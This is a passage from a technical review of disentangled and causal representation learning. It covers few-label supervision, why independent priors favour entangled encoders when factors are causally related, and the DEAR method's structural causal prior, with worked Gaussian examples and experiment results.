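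Experiments suggest the failure is less common than the theorem allows. Shu and colleagues trained 864 models on Shapes3D, a set of rendered objects with six factors such as wall colour and object size. Each model received supervision aimed at one property of one factor. The targeted property generally scored highest, as the theory predicts. But models that scored well on consistency usually scored well on restrictiveness too, although their supervision did not require it. Shu and colleagues attribute this correlation to the models' built-in biases and say it has misled researchers into thinking that labelling a factor is enough to disentangle it. They also found exceptions in a public collection of trained models, including one whose latent consistently represented object colour but also changed the object's shape.

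Models trained with pairs or rankings for every factor reached consistently high disentanglement scores on five data sets, and in some cases beat a model trained with full labels. Pairs are also enough to measure consistency and restrictiveness, so an engineer can choose between trained models without knowing any factor's value.

### How far a few labels go

Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, tested how many labels are enough in practice. They trained more than 52,000 models on four image data sets, with 100 or 1,000 labelled images. For dSprites, a set of simple two-dimensional shapes, 100 images are about 0.01 percent of the data.

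Labels can help in two ways. One is to train many models without labels and then use the labels to pick the best. Locatello and colleagues trained 23,040 models to test this, using four variants of the VAE. Two of the three disentanglement scores they tried, computed with only 100 labels, ranked the models in much the same order as most of the tests that used 10,000 labelled pictures. The third was less reliable because it requires training a classifier for each factor, which is hard with 100 labels when a factor has 183 possible values, as one does in one of the data sets.

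The other way is to use the labels in training. For each labelled picture, Locatello and colleagues added the loss

$$-\sum_i \Big[y_i\log\sigma(r_i(x))+(1-y_i)\log\big(1-\sigma(r_i(x))\big)\Big],$$

where $y_i$ is the label scaled to lie between 0 and 1, $r_i(x)$ is the encoder's mean for latent $i$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into that range. The loss is smallest when $\sigma(r_i(x))=y_i$, so a label of 0.5 pulls the latent towards 0 and a label of 0.9 pulls it towards about 2.2. They trained 28,800 models this way, keeping a tenth of the labels for selection.

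Training on the labels usually worked better. In 70.5 percent of trials with 100 labels and a randomly chosen data set and score, the best method was one that trained on the labels. An encoder trained only on the labelled pictures did worse than methods that also used the unlabelled ones.

Imprecise labels did surprisingly little harm. Locatello and colleagues tried sorting each factor into at most five bins, replacing each label with a random one with 10 percent probability, and labelling only two randomly chosen factors. The table shows how often training on the labels beat using them only to select models.

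| Type of label | Share of trials won by training, with 100 labels |
|---|---|
| Exact | 70.5% |
| Five bins | 64.8% |
| 10% random | 67.5% |
| Two factors only | 50.0% |

With 1,000 labelled pictures, the figure for two factors rose to 62.6 percent. Locatello and colleagues therefore recommend labelling more factors coarsely rather than fewer precisely. This fits the calculus, because an unlabelled factor leaves a gap in the guarantees.

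The number of labels needed also depends on how a method uses them. Valenti and Bacciu's previous method used 12,000 labelled examples for a version of Shapes3D with 12,000 combinations of factor values. Their newer method gives each factor its own block of latents and uses the same 1,000 labelled examples to set the prior for every block. Its accuracy at changing one requested factor was 63 percent, up from 12 percent.

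This work does not establish how many labels are needed when factors are causally related, because Locatello and colleagues assume independent factors and their models never had to separate a cause from its effect. Shen and colleagues also object that the labelled loss does not distinguish between the latent variable, the true factor and its label, which leaves no formal account of what the labels guarantee.

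### Labels that merge factors, and factors without labels

Shen and colleagues define factor $i$ as $\mathbb{E}(y_i\mid x)$, the average value of label $y_i$ for a given picture $x$. For a yes-or-no label such as "young", this is the probability that the person in the picture is labeled young. The definition is practical, but it makes disentanglement depend on how the annotators choose and apply categories.

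Suppose an annotator records only $a+l$, the sum of the pendulum's angle and the light's position. Under Shen and colleagues' definition, the sum is the factor, so a latent equal to $a+l$ counts as disentangled even though it mixes two causes. But setting the sum to zero could mean setting both to zero, or moving the pendulum to 20 degrees and the light to −20. The two settings cast different shadows, so intervening on the sum has no single effect.

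In Shu and colleagues' terms, the merged label doesn't guarantee consistency for either cause, or for the two together, because both can still vary when their sum is fixed. Pairs of pictures that share both the angle and the light's position would at least separate these two from everything else. Adding pairs that share the angle and the background colour would isolate the angle, by the intersection rule. Adding a second label, $a-l$, would still leave the latents linearly mixed.

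An unlabelled factor is a problem if it is correlated with a labelled one. Suppose portraits have labels for smiling, $s$, but not for the warmth of the lighting, $w$, and photographers tend to use warm light for cheerful portraits. Let $w=0.8s+0.6n$, where $s$ and $n$ are independent standard Gaussians. DEAR's prior has a causal model for the labelled latents and separate Gaussian latents for everything else. If those separate latents are independent of the smile latent, none of them can equal $w$. But the model can still fit the data perfectly if one of them encodes $n$ and the decoder computes $w$ from $s$ and $n$.

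The smile latent then measures only smiling, as Shen and colleagues' definition requires. But raising the latent by one unit also raises the warmth of the lighting by 0.8, although smiling doesn't change the lighting. Shu and colleagues' extension of the calculus to factors that nobody can label or pair allows this, because changing a latent may change the unlabelled factors as well as its own. If $w$ were instead the height of the cheeks, which smiling does raise, the same model would be correct. Neither the pictures nor the smile labels distinguish the two cases.

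### What the main methods assume

The DEAR and ICM-VAE papers both describe their supervision as weak, but ICM-VAE needs many more labels. DEAR needs labels for the factors of interest on only a subset of pictures. Komanduri and colleagues train ICM-VAE with a label for every modelled factor on every picture, and its encoder takes both the picture and its labels as input. They leave partially observed labels to future work. The original GraphVAE has an ordering but no labels, so nothing makes its latents correspond to the true factors.

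| Method | Labels or other signal | Pictures that need it | Assumptions about dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE with few labels | Every factor, possibly coarse or noisy | 100 or 1,000 in the tests | Independent factors |
| Share, change or rank pairing | Pairs or rankings for every factor | All pictures in the pairs | Dependence allowed; no graph needed |
| iVAE | An auxiliary variable with enough variation | All | Factors independent once the auxiliary variable is known |
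| GraphVAE, original version | None | None | An ordering of the latents |
| CausalVAE | Every modelled factor | All | Linear causal model |
| DEAR | Every factor of interest | A subset | A supergraph, or at least an ordering |
| ICM-VAE, as published | Every modelled factor | All | The true causal graph |

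## Why assuming independent factors fails when one factor causes another

When a β-VAE is trained with a few labels, the labels pull each latent towards its factor, while the prior pushes the latents towards independence. One encoder can satisfy both if the factors are independent, but not if one causes another, as when the pendulum's angle moves the shadow. Proposition 4 of the DEAR paper, by Shen and colleagues, states that unless the labels are weighted heavily enough, an encoder that mixes the factors has a lower training loss than one that separates them.

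### The argument step by step

The proposition concerns the loss

$$L(E,G)=L_{\text{gen}}(E,G)+\lambda L_{\text{sup}}(E),$$

where $E$ is the encoder, $G$ the decoder and $\lambda$ the label weight. $L_{\text{gen}}$ is the divergence between two joint distributions, one of real pictures with their encoded latents and one of latents drawn from the prior with the pictures decoded from them. Up to a constant, it equals the negative of the evidence lower bound. $L_{\text{sup}}$ measures how far the encoder's latents are from the labels. The proposition assumes that the prior treats the latents as independent and that the causal graph has at least one arrow.

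1. The arrow makes the factors dependent, provided that changing the cause alters the distribution of its effect.
2. A disentangled encoder passes this dependence on to its latents. Each latent is a one-to-one function of its own factor, and such functions cannot remove a dependence.
3. The latents therefore cannot match the prior. The decoder can't help, because it only controls which pictures go with which latents. Even with the best decoder, the disentangled encoder has a generative loss $a$ above zero.
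4. An entangled encoder can match the prior. It converts the dependent factors into independent latents, as in Khemakhem and colleagues' proof, and the decoder reverses the conversion. Its generative loss is zero.
5. Let $b^*$ be the disentangled encoder's label loss and $b$ the lowest label loss of any encoder with zero generative loss. The totals are at least $a+\lambda b^*$ for the disentangled encoder and $\lambda b$ for the entangled one.

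The entangled encoder therefore wins whenever

$$\lambda<\frac{a}{b-b^*},$$

or at any weight if $b\le b^*$. With squared label loss, that second case arises only when the disentangled encoder uses the wrong scale, for example by returning minus three times the factor.

### Two factors with a correlation of 0.8

Let $\xi_1$ be a standard Gaussian factor and let $\xi_2 := 0.8\,\xi_1+0.6\,\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is independent standard Gaussian noise. Both factors have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. Very roughly, $\xi_1$ is the pendulum's angle, $\xi_2$ is the shadow's position and $\epsilon$ is the influence of the light. Suppose every picture determines its factors and has exact labels, the label loss is the squared error summed over both latents, and the prior is standard normal.

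The disentangled encoder returns $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$ themselves, so $b^*=0$. Its latents have the right means and variances but the wrong correlation. The resulting divergence from the prior is the mutual information between the factors, which measures how much one reveals about the other:

$$a=-\tfrac12\ln(1-0.8^2)=0.511\text{ nats}.$$

Rescaling or bending each latent separately leaves the mutual information unchanged, so no disentangled encoder can do better.

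To reach zero generative loss, an encoder has to whiten the factors, meaning that it returns uncorrelated latents with variance 1. Many encoders do this, but *Optimal whitening and decorrelation* (2015) proves that the symmetric version stays closest to the original variables in squared distance. Here it is

$$z_1=1.49\,\xi_1-0.75\,\xi_2,\qquad z_2=-0.75\,\xi_1+1.49\,\xi_2.$$

Each latent has a correlation of 0.894 with its own factor. The latent and the factor both have variance 1, so their expected squared difference is $2-2(0.894)=0.211$. Summing over the two latents gives $b=0.422$. Nonlinear encoders cannot improve on this when the factors are Gaussian.

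The threshold is $0.511/0.422$, or about 1.21. With a label weight of 1, the total loss is 0.422 for the entangled encoder and 0.511 for the disentangled one. In the entangled model, raising $z_1$ by 1 raises the first factor by 0.89 and the second by 0.45, so traversing $z_1$ would move the pendulum and its shadow together.

Another encoder with zero generative loss returns $\xi_1$ and $\epsilon$. Its label loss is higher, at 0.8, because $\epsilon$ has only a 0.6 correlation with the second factor. So an independent prior can describe the noise terms of a structural causal model, but not the factors that the model computes from them.

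The threshold is close to 1 when the correlation is weak, reaches 2.0 at a correlation of 0.99, and grows without limit as the correlation approaches 1. In the original Pendulum pictures, where the shadow is an exact function of its causes, $a$ is infinite. Random errors in the labels do not change the threshold, because they add the same amount to $b$ and $b^*$.

The proof treats the encoder as deterministic, and its conclusion may not hold if the encoder adds noise. For example, an encoder could multiply each factor by 0.7 and add noise with variance 0.51 in each latent and covariance −0.392 between them. The noise covariance exactly cancels the covariance of the scaled factors, so the latents match the prior even though the encoder's mean is disentangled. The usual VAE encoder cannot do this because its noise is uncorrelated across latents.

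### Raising the label weight

One simple remedy would be to set the label weight above the threshold in the formula. Shen and colleagues accept that this would work in theory, but argue that nobody can estimate the threshold in a real application because the factors' distribution is unknown. They add that a very large weight makes the generative model hard to train because the label loss dominates the objective.

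The theory also has a problem, because the threshold only marks where the disentangled encoder has a lower loss than encoders whose latents are fully independent. An encoder that partly whitens the factors can have a lower loss than either. The table gives total losses for the example, including those of a partly whitening encoder whose amount of whitening minimises the loss.

| Label weight | Independent latents | Disentangled | Partly whitened | First latent when partly whitened |
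|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.422 | 0.511 | 0.217 | $1.27\,\xi_1-0.39\,\xi_2$ |
| 5 | 2.11 | 0.511 | 0.391 | $1.11\,\xi_1-0.15\,\xi_2$ |
| 100 | 42.2 | 0.511 | 0.502 | $1.01\,\xi_1-0.01\,\xi_2$ |

DEAR gives the label loss a weight of 5 in all its experiments. This is well above 1.21, but with an independent prior the best encoder is still entangled. Starting from the disentangled encoder, a small step towards independence reduces the generative loss in proportion to the step, while the label loss rises only with the square of the step. Some mixing therefore lowers the total loss at every finite weight. At a weight of 100, the mixing is too small to matter, provided that the decoder still trains properly.

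Noise in the pictures limits the remedy further. Funke, Vicol and colleagues (2021) show this in *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* with a similar example, which also has two labelled Gaussian factors with a correlation of 0.8, but whose observations are the factors plus noise. A regression trained only on the labels estimates the first factor as 0.81 times the first observation plus 0.14 times the second, because the second helps to correct for noise in the first. It explains 91.9 percent of the factors' variance on data like its training data, but 87.6 percent when the factors are uncorrelated. Shen and colleagues define a factor as the average label given the picture, so this regression is disentangled under their definition even though it relies on a correlation that may not last.

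Forcing the two latents to be independent made matters much worse in the same example, cutting the variance explained to 69.8 percent on similar data. Funke and colleagues prove that when two factors are dependent, independent latents must lose information about at least one of them. Łazęcka and Szczurek (2026), in *The Trade-off Between Covariate Dependence and Latent Structure in Representation Learning*, extend this to any number of correlated labels when the latents can be remixed linearly, proving that requiring uncorrelated latents never increases the total covariance between latents and their labels, and usually lowers it. In the example with exact labels, the total falls from 2 to 1.79, or to 1.2 under the stricter requirement that each latent be uncorrelated with the other factor's label.

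### What happened in 4,260 models

Proposition 4 shows which encoder has the lower loss, but it doesn't show that training will find that encoder. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) tested what training finds on a large scale in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*. They sampled images from data sets with known factors so that two factors rose and fell together while the rest stayed independent. They trained 2,880 models without labels, using six variants of the VAE, six settings per variant and five random seeds, and another 1,380 models on pairs of images.

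Träuble and colleagues measured entanglement by training a model to predict each factor from the latents and recording how much each prediction depended on each latent. A pair of factors scores highly if the predictions of both depend strongly on the same latent. The table shows the average scores at the strongest correlation used in the unsupervised runs, where one factor stays close to a linear function of the other.

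| Data set | Correlated factors | Their score | Typical score of other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | Object size and viewing angle | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| Shapes3D | Object colour and size | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| Shapes3D | Object colour and viewing angle | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| MPI3D, a robot arm | Two directions of the arm's movement | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| dSprites | Orientation and horizontal position | 0.17 | 0.13 |

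Correlation has a large effect in Shapes3D and a modest one elsewhere. The robot arm's two movements scored 0.16 without correlation, and correlation added only 0.04. In the first Shapes3D case, the score fell to 0.13 when the correlation was weak, compared with 0.08 when there was none.

Traversals of a strongly affected model showed the kind of mixing that the Gaussian example predicts. One latent changed the object's size and viewing angle together, along the line of the correlation, and another changed them across that line. The model could still reconstruct combinations that never occurred in training, such as a large object at a small viewing angle, and placed them sensibly in its latent space. So it had kept the information about both factors, even though its latent axes did not line up with them.

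This made the mixing fairly easy to correct. Träuble and colleagues fitted a linear regression from the two mixed latents to the true factors and replaced the latents with its predictions. With 100 labels, the score for size and viewing angle fell from 0.38 to 0.17, and 10,000 labels lowered it only to 0.15. Linear regression failed in some cases, including for factors with no natural order, such as colour. A small neural network with 1,000 labels reduced the score for colour and size from 0.30 to 0.16, but for colour and viewing angle only from 0.25 to 0.20. The correction also leaves the prior unchanged. The corrected latents are correlated again, so sampling them independently would produce combinations that the data do not contain.

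Training on pairs of pictures that differed in one factor worked better. The method averaged the latents that appeared to be the same in both pictures. The pairs respected the correlation, so size usually changed only a little when the viewing angle stayed fixed. Even so, many of the 360 models trained this way reached a perfect score on DCI, a common measure of how closely each latent tracks a single factor. These models still had an independent prior. Shen and colleagues say that methods with such a prior fail "even under supervision", but their proof covers only supervision through an added label loss.

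### The same result in terms of likelihood

Träuble and colleagues also prove a result similar to Proposition 4, but without labels. If the factors are dependent and the prior is independent, a disentangled model cannot match the true distribution of the pictures, but some entangled model can. In the Gaussian example, the best disentangled model falls short of the optimal average log-likelihood by 0.511 nats per picture, which equals $a$. When the factors are independent, as in the theorem of Locatello and colleagues, entangled models can match the disentangled model's likelihood but not exceed it. With dependent factors they can exceed it, so more data and better optimisation make the problem worse.

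The two results analyse different objectives. Maximum likelihood depends only on the distribution of pictures, whereas $L_{\text{gen}}$ also includes the encoder and is never smaller than the shortfall in log-likelihood. Shen and colleagues consider their version more direct because it analyses the loss that disentanglement methods minimise, including the labels. They also point out that the experiments correlate factors only in pairs, although one cause can have several effects.

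*Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* (Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2022) later tested more complicated correlation patterns with over 20,000 models. On Shapes3D, the β-VAE's median DCI disentanglement score was 71 out of 100 with independent factors, 72 with one correlated pair, 37 with three pairs and 38 when one factor was correlated with all the others. Averaging over six factors can evidently hide the entanglement of a single pair.

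### Weaker requirements than independence

Instead of independence, Roth and colleagues require that every combination of two latents' values be possible, however rare. For example, cows usually stand on grass and camels on sand, but a cow can stand on sand. Adding a penalty based on this idea to the β-VAE raised the median from 38 to 64 when one factor was correlated with all the others, but only from 37 to 48 with three correlated pairs. The original Pendulum pictures don't meet this requirement or the similar one in Simon and colleagues' theorem.

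Funke and colleagues instead require the latents to be independent among examples that share the same value of a labelled factor. This permits the correlation between the factors but no further dependence. In their noisy Gaussian example, a model trained this way explained 90.9 percent of the variance whether or not the factors were correlated at test time. They also trained classifiers on CelebA photographs chosen so that most of the men were smiling and most of the women were not. An ordinary classifier failed to recognise 49 percent of the men who were not smiling, while one trained with the conditional requirement missed 25 percent.

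This approach can fail if the labels are too coarse. *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations* (2026) finds that when a group contains several types of example, and the types are correlated with another attribute, enforcing independence within the group discards information about the types.

### A common cause or a direct one

Proposition 4 holds regardless of which factor causes the other, because its proof uses only their joint distribution. The penalty would still be 0.511 nats if neither Gaussian factor affected the other and a third variable influenced both, as long as their joint distribution were the same.

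In *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms*, Suter, Miladinović and colleagues (2018) base their account of disentanglement on this second case. They call a data-generating process disentangled if its factors never cause one another, though they may share causes. Their example is a 3D printer that can make certain shapes only in some colours. Shape and colour are correlated, but repainting an object does not change its shape. The factors are independent given their shared causes. The paper also proposes a score for how stable latents remain when other factors change.

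To see the difference, compare two models in which the factors have exactly the same joint distribution:

- Direct cause: $\xi_2 := 0.8\,\xi_1+0.6\,\epsilon$.
- Common cause: $\xi_1 := 0.894\,c+0.447\,\epsilon_1$ and $\xi_2 := 0.894\,c+0.447\,\epsilon_2$, where $c$ is a standard Gaussian that influences both.

In both models, observing $\xi_1=2$ raises the expected value of $\xi_2$ to 1.6. Intervening to set $\xi_1$ to 2 also raises that expected value to 1.6 in the first model, but leaves it at zero in the second. A latent traversal therefore simulates an intervention correctly in the second model but not in the first.

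The iVAE's prior suits only the second model, with $c$ as the auxiliary variable. Suter and colleagues would not count the angle, the light and the shadow as three factors of a disentangled process, because the first two cause the third. DEAR allows one factor to cause another by using a structural causal model as the prior over its latents.

Träuble and colleagues trained models on pairs of pictures, assuming either that the two correlated factors had a common cause or that one caused the other. With a common cause, they could freely redraw either factor in the second picture. With a direct cause, they could freely redraw only the cause while holding the effect fixed, and any change in the effect still had to follow the cause. Both sets of models disentangled the two factors well, and the direct-cause models did so even at a correlation stronger than any in the unsupervised runs. The researchers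 chose the direction of causation when they made the pairs, so the models did not have to discover it.

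## DEAR: a structural causal model as the prior

DEAR removes the conflict between labels and prior by using a structural causal model as the prior. It learns the strengths of the causal links between latents along with the encoder and decoder. An encoder that separates a cause from its effect can then match the prior, because the prior's latents also depend on one another.

### Building the prior

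Shen and colleagues borrow the form of their causal model from Yu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *DAG-GNN*, who used it to learn a graph among variables they could observe. DEAR applies it to latents:

$$z=f\big((I-A^\top)^{-1}h(\epsilon)\big).$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a list of independent standard Gaussian noise terms, one per latent. The matrix $A$ holds the arrows: $A_{ij}$ is the strength of the arrow from latent $i$ to latent $j$, or zero if there is no arrow. The functions $f$ and $h$ act on each coordinate separately. If $f$ is invertible, the formula amounts to one equation per latent:

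$$f_j^{-1}(z_j)=\sum_i A_{ij}\,f_i^{-1}(z_i)+h_j(\epsilon_j).$$

Each latent, after its own change of scale, is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus noise. In the experiments, $h$ leaves the noise unchanged and $f$ is either linear or piecewise linear.

DEAR learns the weights of the arrows in the user's supergraph and keeps every other entry of $A$ at zero. Because the supergraph has no cycles, DEAR doesn't need the constraint that graph-learning methods often use to prevent cycles.

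The two Gaussian factors from the previous section, with $\xi_2:=0.8\,\xi_1+0.6\,\epsilon$, fit this form. Set $A_{12}=4/3$, let $f_1$ leave its input unchanged, and let $f_2$ multiply its input by 0.6. Then $z_1=\epsilon_1$ and

$$z_2=0.6\big(\tfrac43\epsilon_1+\epsilon_2\big)=0.8\,\epsilon_1+0.6\,\epsilon_2.$$

An encoder that returns the two factors now has a generative loss of zero, compared with 0.511 nats under the independent prior. The arrow's weight is 1.33 rather than 0.8 because $f_2$ rescales the result, so the size of a learned weight means little unless we also know the scaling in $f$.

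### Extra latents for everything else

Many things besides the six attributes that a user might label, such as background and lighting, affect a photograph of a face. DEAR represents these with the separate Gaussian latents mentioned earlier, and Shen and colleagues call the combined prior a composite prior. Six of the 100 latents they use for CelebA are in the causal model, as are four of the six they use for Pendulum.

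Komanduri and colleagues note in their survey that DEAR still needs access to every variable in the causal model, so it cannot add an unlabelled factor to the graph.

### Why training needs a discriminator

The loss has the same two parts as before, except that the generative part now also depends on the prior $F$:

$$L(E,G,F)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_E(x,z)\,\|\,p_{G,F}(x,z)\big)+\lambda L_{\text{sup}}(E).$$

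Here $q_E$ and $p_{G,F}$ are the encoded and generated joint distributions from the previous section, except that the latents in $p_{G,F}$ now come from the causal prior. An ordinary VAE can compute its loss because its decoder has a simple Gaussian form. DEAR's generator adds noise at every layer, which makes its pictures more realistic but leaves no formula for the probability of a picture.

Shen and colleagues give the causal prior as a second reason for adversarial training. The version of the prior they use would not require adversarial training on its own, because $f$ is invertible and $h$ is the identity, so one can compute the density of the latents exactly. The general form can require it, because it allows causal models without a computable density. GraphVAE needs an explicit formula for the divergence and so restricts its causal model to additive Gaussian noise.

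DEAR instead estimates the gradient of the loss, with a technique that Shen, Zhang and Chen introduced in *Bidirectional Generative Modeling Using Adversarial Gradient Estimation* (2020). The gradient depends on the log-ratio $D^*(x,z)=\log\,[q_E(x,z)/p_{G,F}(x,z)]$, which nobody can compute directly. But a classifier that distinguishes the two kinds of pair as well as possible has exactly this quantity as its log-odds, so the discriminator provides an estimate. One pass through the algorithm goes as follows:

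1. Draw 128 training pictures and 128 noise vectors, and turn the noise into latents with the causal prior.
2. Encode the pictures and decode the latents. This gives 128 encoded pairs and 128 generated pairs.
3. Update the discriminator to tell them apart.
4. Draw a fresh batch, this time with labels for some of the pictures.
5. Update the generator and the prior so that generated pairs look more like encoded ones.
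6. Update the encoder so that encoded pairs look more like generated ones and its latents agree better with the labels.

The labels directly supervise only the encoder. They affect the prior indirectly, because it is trained to match the distribution of the encoder's latents. The weights in $A$ therefore summarise how the labelled factors vary together in the training data. The two parts of the loss use separate samples, so DEAR can train on a small labelled set and a large unlabelled one.

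### Intervening by replacing one equation

To intervene on latent $i$, DEAR replaces its equation with $z_i=c$, recomputes the latents downstream and decodes the result.

In the Gaussian example, suppose a picture has latents $(1,\,1.4)$. The second equation gives $1.4=0.8+0.6\,\epsilon_2$, so $\epsilon_2=1$. Setting the first latent to 0 while keeping this noise gives $(0,\,0.6)$. If we redraw the noise instead, the second latent has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.6. A traversal would give $(0,\,1.4)$, because it changes the first latent without updating the second. Setting the second latent to 0 leaves the first at 1, because the arrow runs from the first to the second.

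Kocaoglu, Snyder and colleagues (2017), in *CausalGAN*, had already generated faces from a causal model, but its variables were the labels themselves. They assume a known causal graph and train in two stages. The first network, whose structure follows the graph, generates binary labels, and the second generates faces from those labels. They use moustaches to show how intervening differs from conditioning. Conditioned on moustache = 1, the model should produce only men, because gender affects moustaches and the data contain no women with them. Under the intervention do(moustache = 1), it should produce men and women in their usual proportions, all with moustaches.

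CausalGAN needs labels for every image and has no encoder, so it cannot edit an existing photograph or provide latents for another task. Its attributes are also binary, so the images changed abruptly along its traversals in Shen and colleagues' comparison. Some traversals also altered more than one attribute.

CausalGAN and DEAR can both produce combinations of factors that the training data do not contain. CausalGAN generated women with moustaches, and DEAR generated bald women and pendulums with physically impossible shadows. The causal model can specify such a combination, but the generator has to extrapolate to produce an image of it. Kocaoglu and colleagues' guarantee for interventions assumes that every combination of labels has some chance of occurring, so it doesn't cover CausalGAN's images of women with moustaches.

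### Proposition 5 and its proof

Proposition 5 of the DEAR paper is the counterpart of Proposition 4, which showed that an independent prior can favour an entangled encoder. It assumes that the encoder and generator can represent any function and that the causal prior can reproduce the factors' true distribution (Assumption 1). Every encoder that minimises the total expected loss is then disentangled. The proof runs as follows:

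1. Take one picture and one yes-or-no label, and let $p$ be the probability that the label is "yes" for that picture. If the encoder's latent implies a probability $s$, the expected label loss is $-p\log s-(1-p)\log(1-s)$. Its derivative is zero only at $s=p$, so the best latent is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Since Shen and colleagues define the factor as $p$, this latent is a one-to-one function of it. With a squared loss, the best latent equals the factor.
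2. The causal prior can reproduce the distribution of these latents. By assumption it can reproduce that of the factors, and a change to each $f_i$ does the rest.
3. With a matching prior, a sufficiently flexible generator can also reproduce the pictures that go with each set of latents. The generative loss then falls to zero, its lowest possible value.
4. The encoder from step 1 therefore minimises both parts of the loss at once. Any other encoder has a higher label loss and nothing to gain in return, whatever the positive weight $\lambda$.

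In the full version, the prior also learns the graph if only one set of arrows within the supergraph can produce the factors' distribution.

Step 1 identifies the factors without using the prior. With unlimited labels, a plain network trained only to predict them would learn the same disentangled latents. The causal prior contributes a generative model that doesn't pull the encoder away from those latents.

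The encoder can be disentangled even if the prior's arrows are wrong. In the Gaussian example, a prior in which $\xi_2$ causes $\xi_1$ can reproduce the same joint distribution, so the generative loss is again zero and the encoder is again disentangled. But an intervention on $\xi_1$ would then leave $\xi_2$ unchanged, as in the common-cause model of the previous section. Kocaoglu and colleagues point out that, in general, a model with wrong arrows can match every conditional distribution and still predict the effects of interventions incorrectly. DEAR therefore relies on the labels to identify the factors and on the user-supplied ordering to make interventions correct.

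Shen and colleagues accept that their result is narrower than general identifiability, which they say researchers should study under much weaker supervision, as in the iVAE. They also state that the result holds only at the population level, that is, for expected losses over the full distribution of pictures and labels. It therefore gives no guarantee for an encoder trained with 162 labelled faces.

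Shen and colleagues' own Pendulum simulator violates Assumption 1, which they call reasonable because their causal model is so general. A pendulum of length 9.5 raised to the horizontal casts a shadow 9.5 units long wherever the light is. At 45 degrees from the vertical, its shadow is 13.4 units long when the light is 45 degrees above the horizon and 18.4 when the light is 30 degrees above. DEAR's prior adds up the contributions of the pendulum and the light, so if moving the light makes no difference at one pendulum angle, it can make no difference at any other. The prior can therefore only approximate the true rule, and some of the conflict with the labels returns. Fan, Kou and Gao (2023), in *Causal Flow-based Variational Auto-Encoder for Disentangled Causal Representation Learning*, raise a related objection, that DEAR's fixed transformation function may not match the true causal one.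 Training learns $f$ and $A$ but cannot change the additive form.

### Conditions for consistency

Shen and colleagues also prove a consistency theorem for the algorithm. As the numbers of unlabelled pictures, labels and discriminator samples grow in a suitable way, the loss of the trained model converges in probability to the lowest achievable loss. The main conditions are:

- The parameters lie in a closed, bounded set, and the loss varies smoothly with them.
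- The discriminator can represent the true log-ratio $D^*$ for every parameter setting, and its values and first two derivatives stay within fixed bounds.
- The networks' outputs and gradients are bounded, and the distributions don't drift off to infinity.
- The discriminator trains on different data from the rest of the model.
- The loss satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which means that its distance from the minimum is at most a constant times the squared size of its gradient.

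The last condition rules out bad local minima, because the gradient can vanish only where the loss is at its lowest. Shen and colleagues cite work showing that it holds for some deep networks, but they do not show that it holds for DEAR. The bound on the log-ratio is also strict, and even two Gaussians with different means violate it because their log density ratio is unbounded. The published algorithm also draws the discriminator's images from the same training set as the rest of the model. The theorem shows that the method is sound under ideal conditions, but it gives no convergence rate, so a user cannot work out from it how many labels to collect.

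### Experiments on pendulums and faces

In their noisy version of Pendulum, Shen and colleagues gave 20 percent of the pictures a random shadow. The training, validation and test sets each had 6,724 pictures. They also trained on 162,770 CelebA photographs, using two sets of six attributes each. One set centres on smiling, which affects whether the mouth is open. The other consists of youth, gender, a receding hairline, make-up, chubbiness and bags under the eyes.

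Traversals on the faces showed the same contrast as those on Pendulum. Changing DEAR's smile latent changed the smile without opening or closing the mouth, while changing the smile latent of a β-VAE trained with the same labels altered both. The β-VAE's latents for narrow eyes and chubbiness had no visible effect.

Shen and colleagues evaluated the latents quantitatively by training small classifiers on them. The CelebA target was positive for young women who wore make-up and had none of the other three attributes. The first test measured accuracy after training the classifier on 100 or 10,000 examples. The second was the robustness test described earlier, with an open mouth as the misleading attribute. The table gives accuracies in percent. TCVAE is another VAE variant that penalises dependence among latents, and ResNet-50 is a standard image classifier.

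| Method on CelebA | 100 examples | 10,000 examples | Worst group | Average in robustness test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 68.1 | 79.5 | 59.1 | 82.1 |
| ResNet-50 that also learns the factor labels | 76.8 | 83.8 | 59.2 | 82.1 |
| VAE with labels | 77.1 | 79.9 | 60.5 | 79.5 |
| TCVAE with labels | 77.1 | 81.6 | 64.9 | 81.6 |
| GraphVAE with labels | 67.9 | 72.1 | 50.5 | 76.0 |
| DEAR, nonlinear $f$ | 84.4 | 85.1 | 77.0 | 83.6 |
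| DEAR, nonlinear $f$, 10% of labels | 80.3 | 80.9 | 70.4 | 81.9 |

DEAR needs very few examples of the new task, since increasing them from 100 to 10,000 adds less than one point of accuracy. This is plausible because the target is a simple function of six attributes that the encoder has already learned to measure. For the same reason, 85 percent accuracy seems modest. Latents that captured all six attributes exactly would determine the target, so the remaining errors must come from imperfect latents or inconsistent labels.

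On Pendulum, the task was to detect the random shadows. With 100 examples, DEAR reached 90.6 percent accuracy, GraphVAE 86.1 and ResNet-50 79.7, which is no better than the roughly 80 percent from always answering "normal". With all the examples, DEAR's lead over GraphVAE shrank to 92.6 percent against 91.9. In the robustness test, a blue background took the place of the open mouth. DEAR's worst-group accuracy was about 75 percent, compared with 60 for ordinary training and 21 for the VAE with labels.

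### Is it the causal prior that helps?

Shen and colleagues attribute the VAEs' weaker results mainly to the independent prior. But DEAR differs from the VAEs in both its prior and its adversarial training, so the published comparisons on Pendulum and CelebA don't isolate the prior's effect. Those comparisons don't include DEAR with an independent prior on the same data, although their public code has that option.

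A version of DEAR without the causal prior was trained on MPI3D, a set of robot-arm pictures whose factors are independent. With about 100 labelled pictures, it scored 0.96 on a disentanglement measure, compared with 0.58 for a TCVAE. A good deal of DEAR's advantage may therefore come from adversarial training.

GraphVAE changes the prior without the adversarial training. *Variational Autoencoders with Jointly Optimized Latent Dependency Structure* (He et al., 2019) introduced it to make VAEs more expressive, and tested this on digits, handwritten characters and small photographs. On Pendulum, GraphVAE with labels did slightly better than the VAEs with labels, which suggests that the prior helps a little. On CelebA, it did worse than all of them. But GraphVAE puts its whole latent space into the causal model, leaving no latents for the rest of the face, so the CelebA result is weak evidence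 about causal priors.

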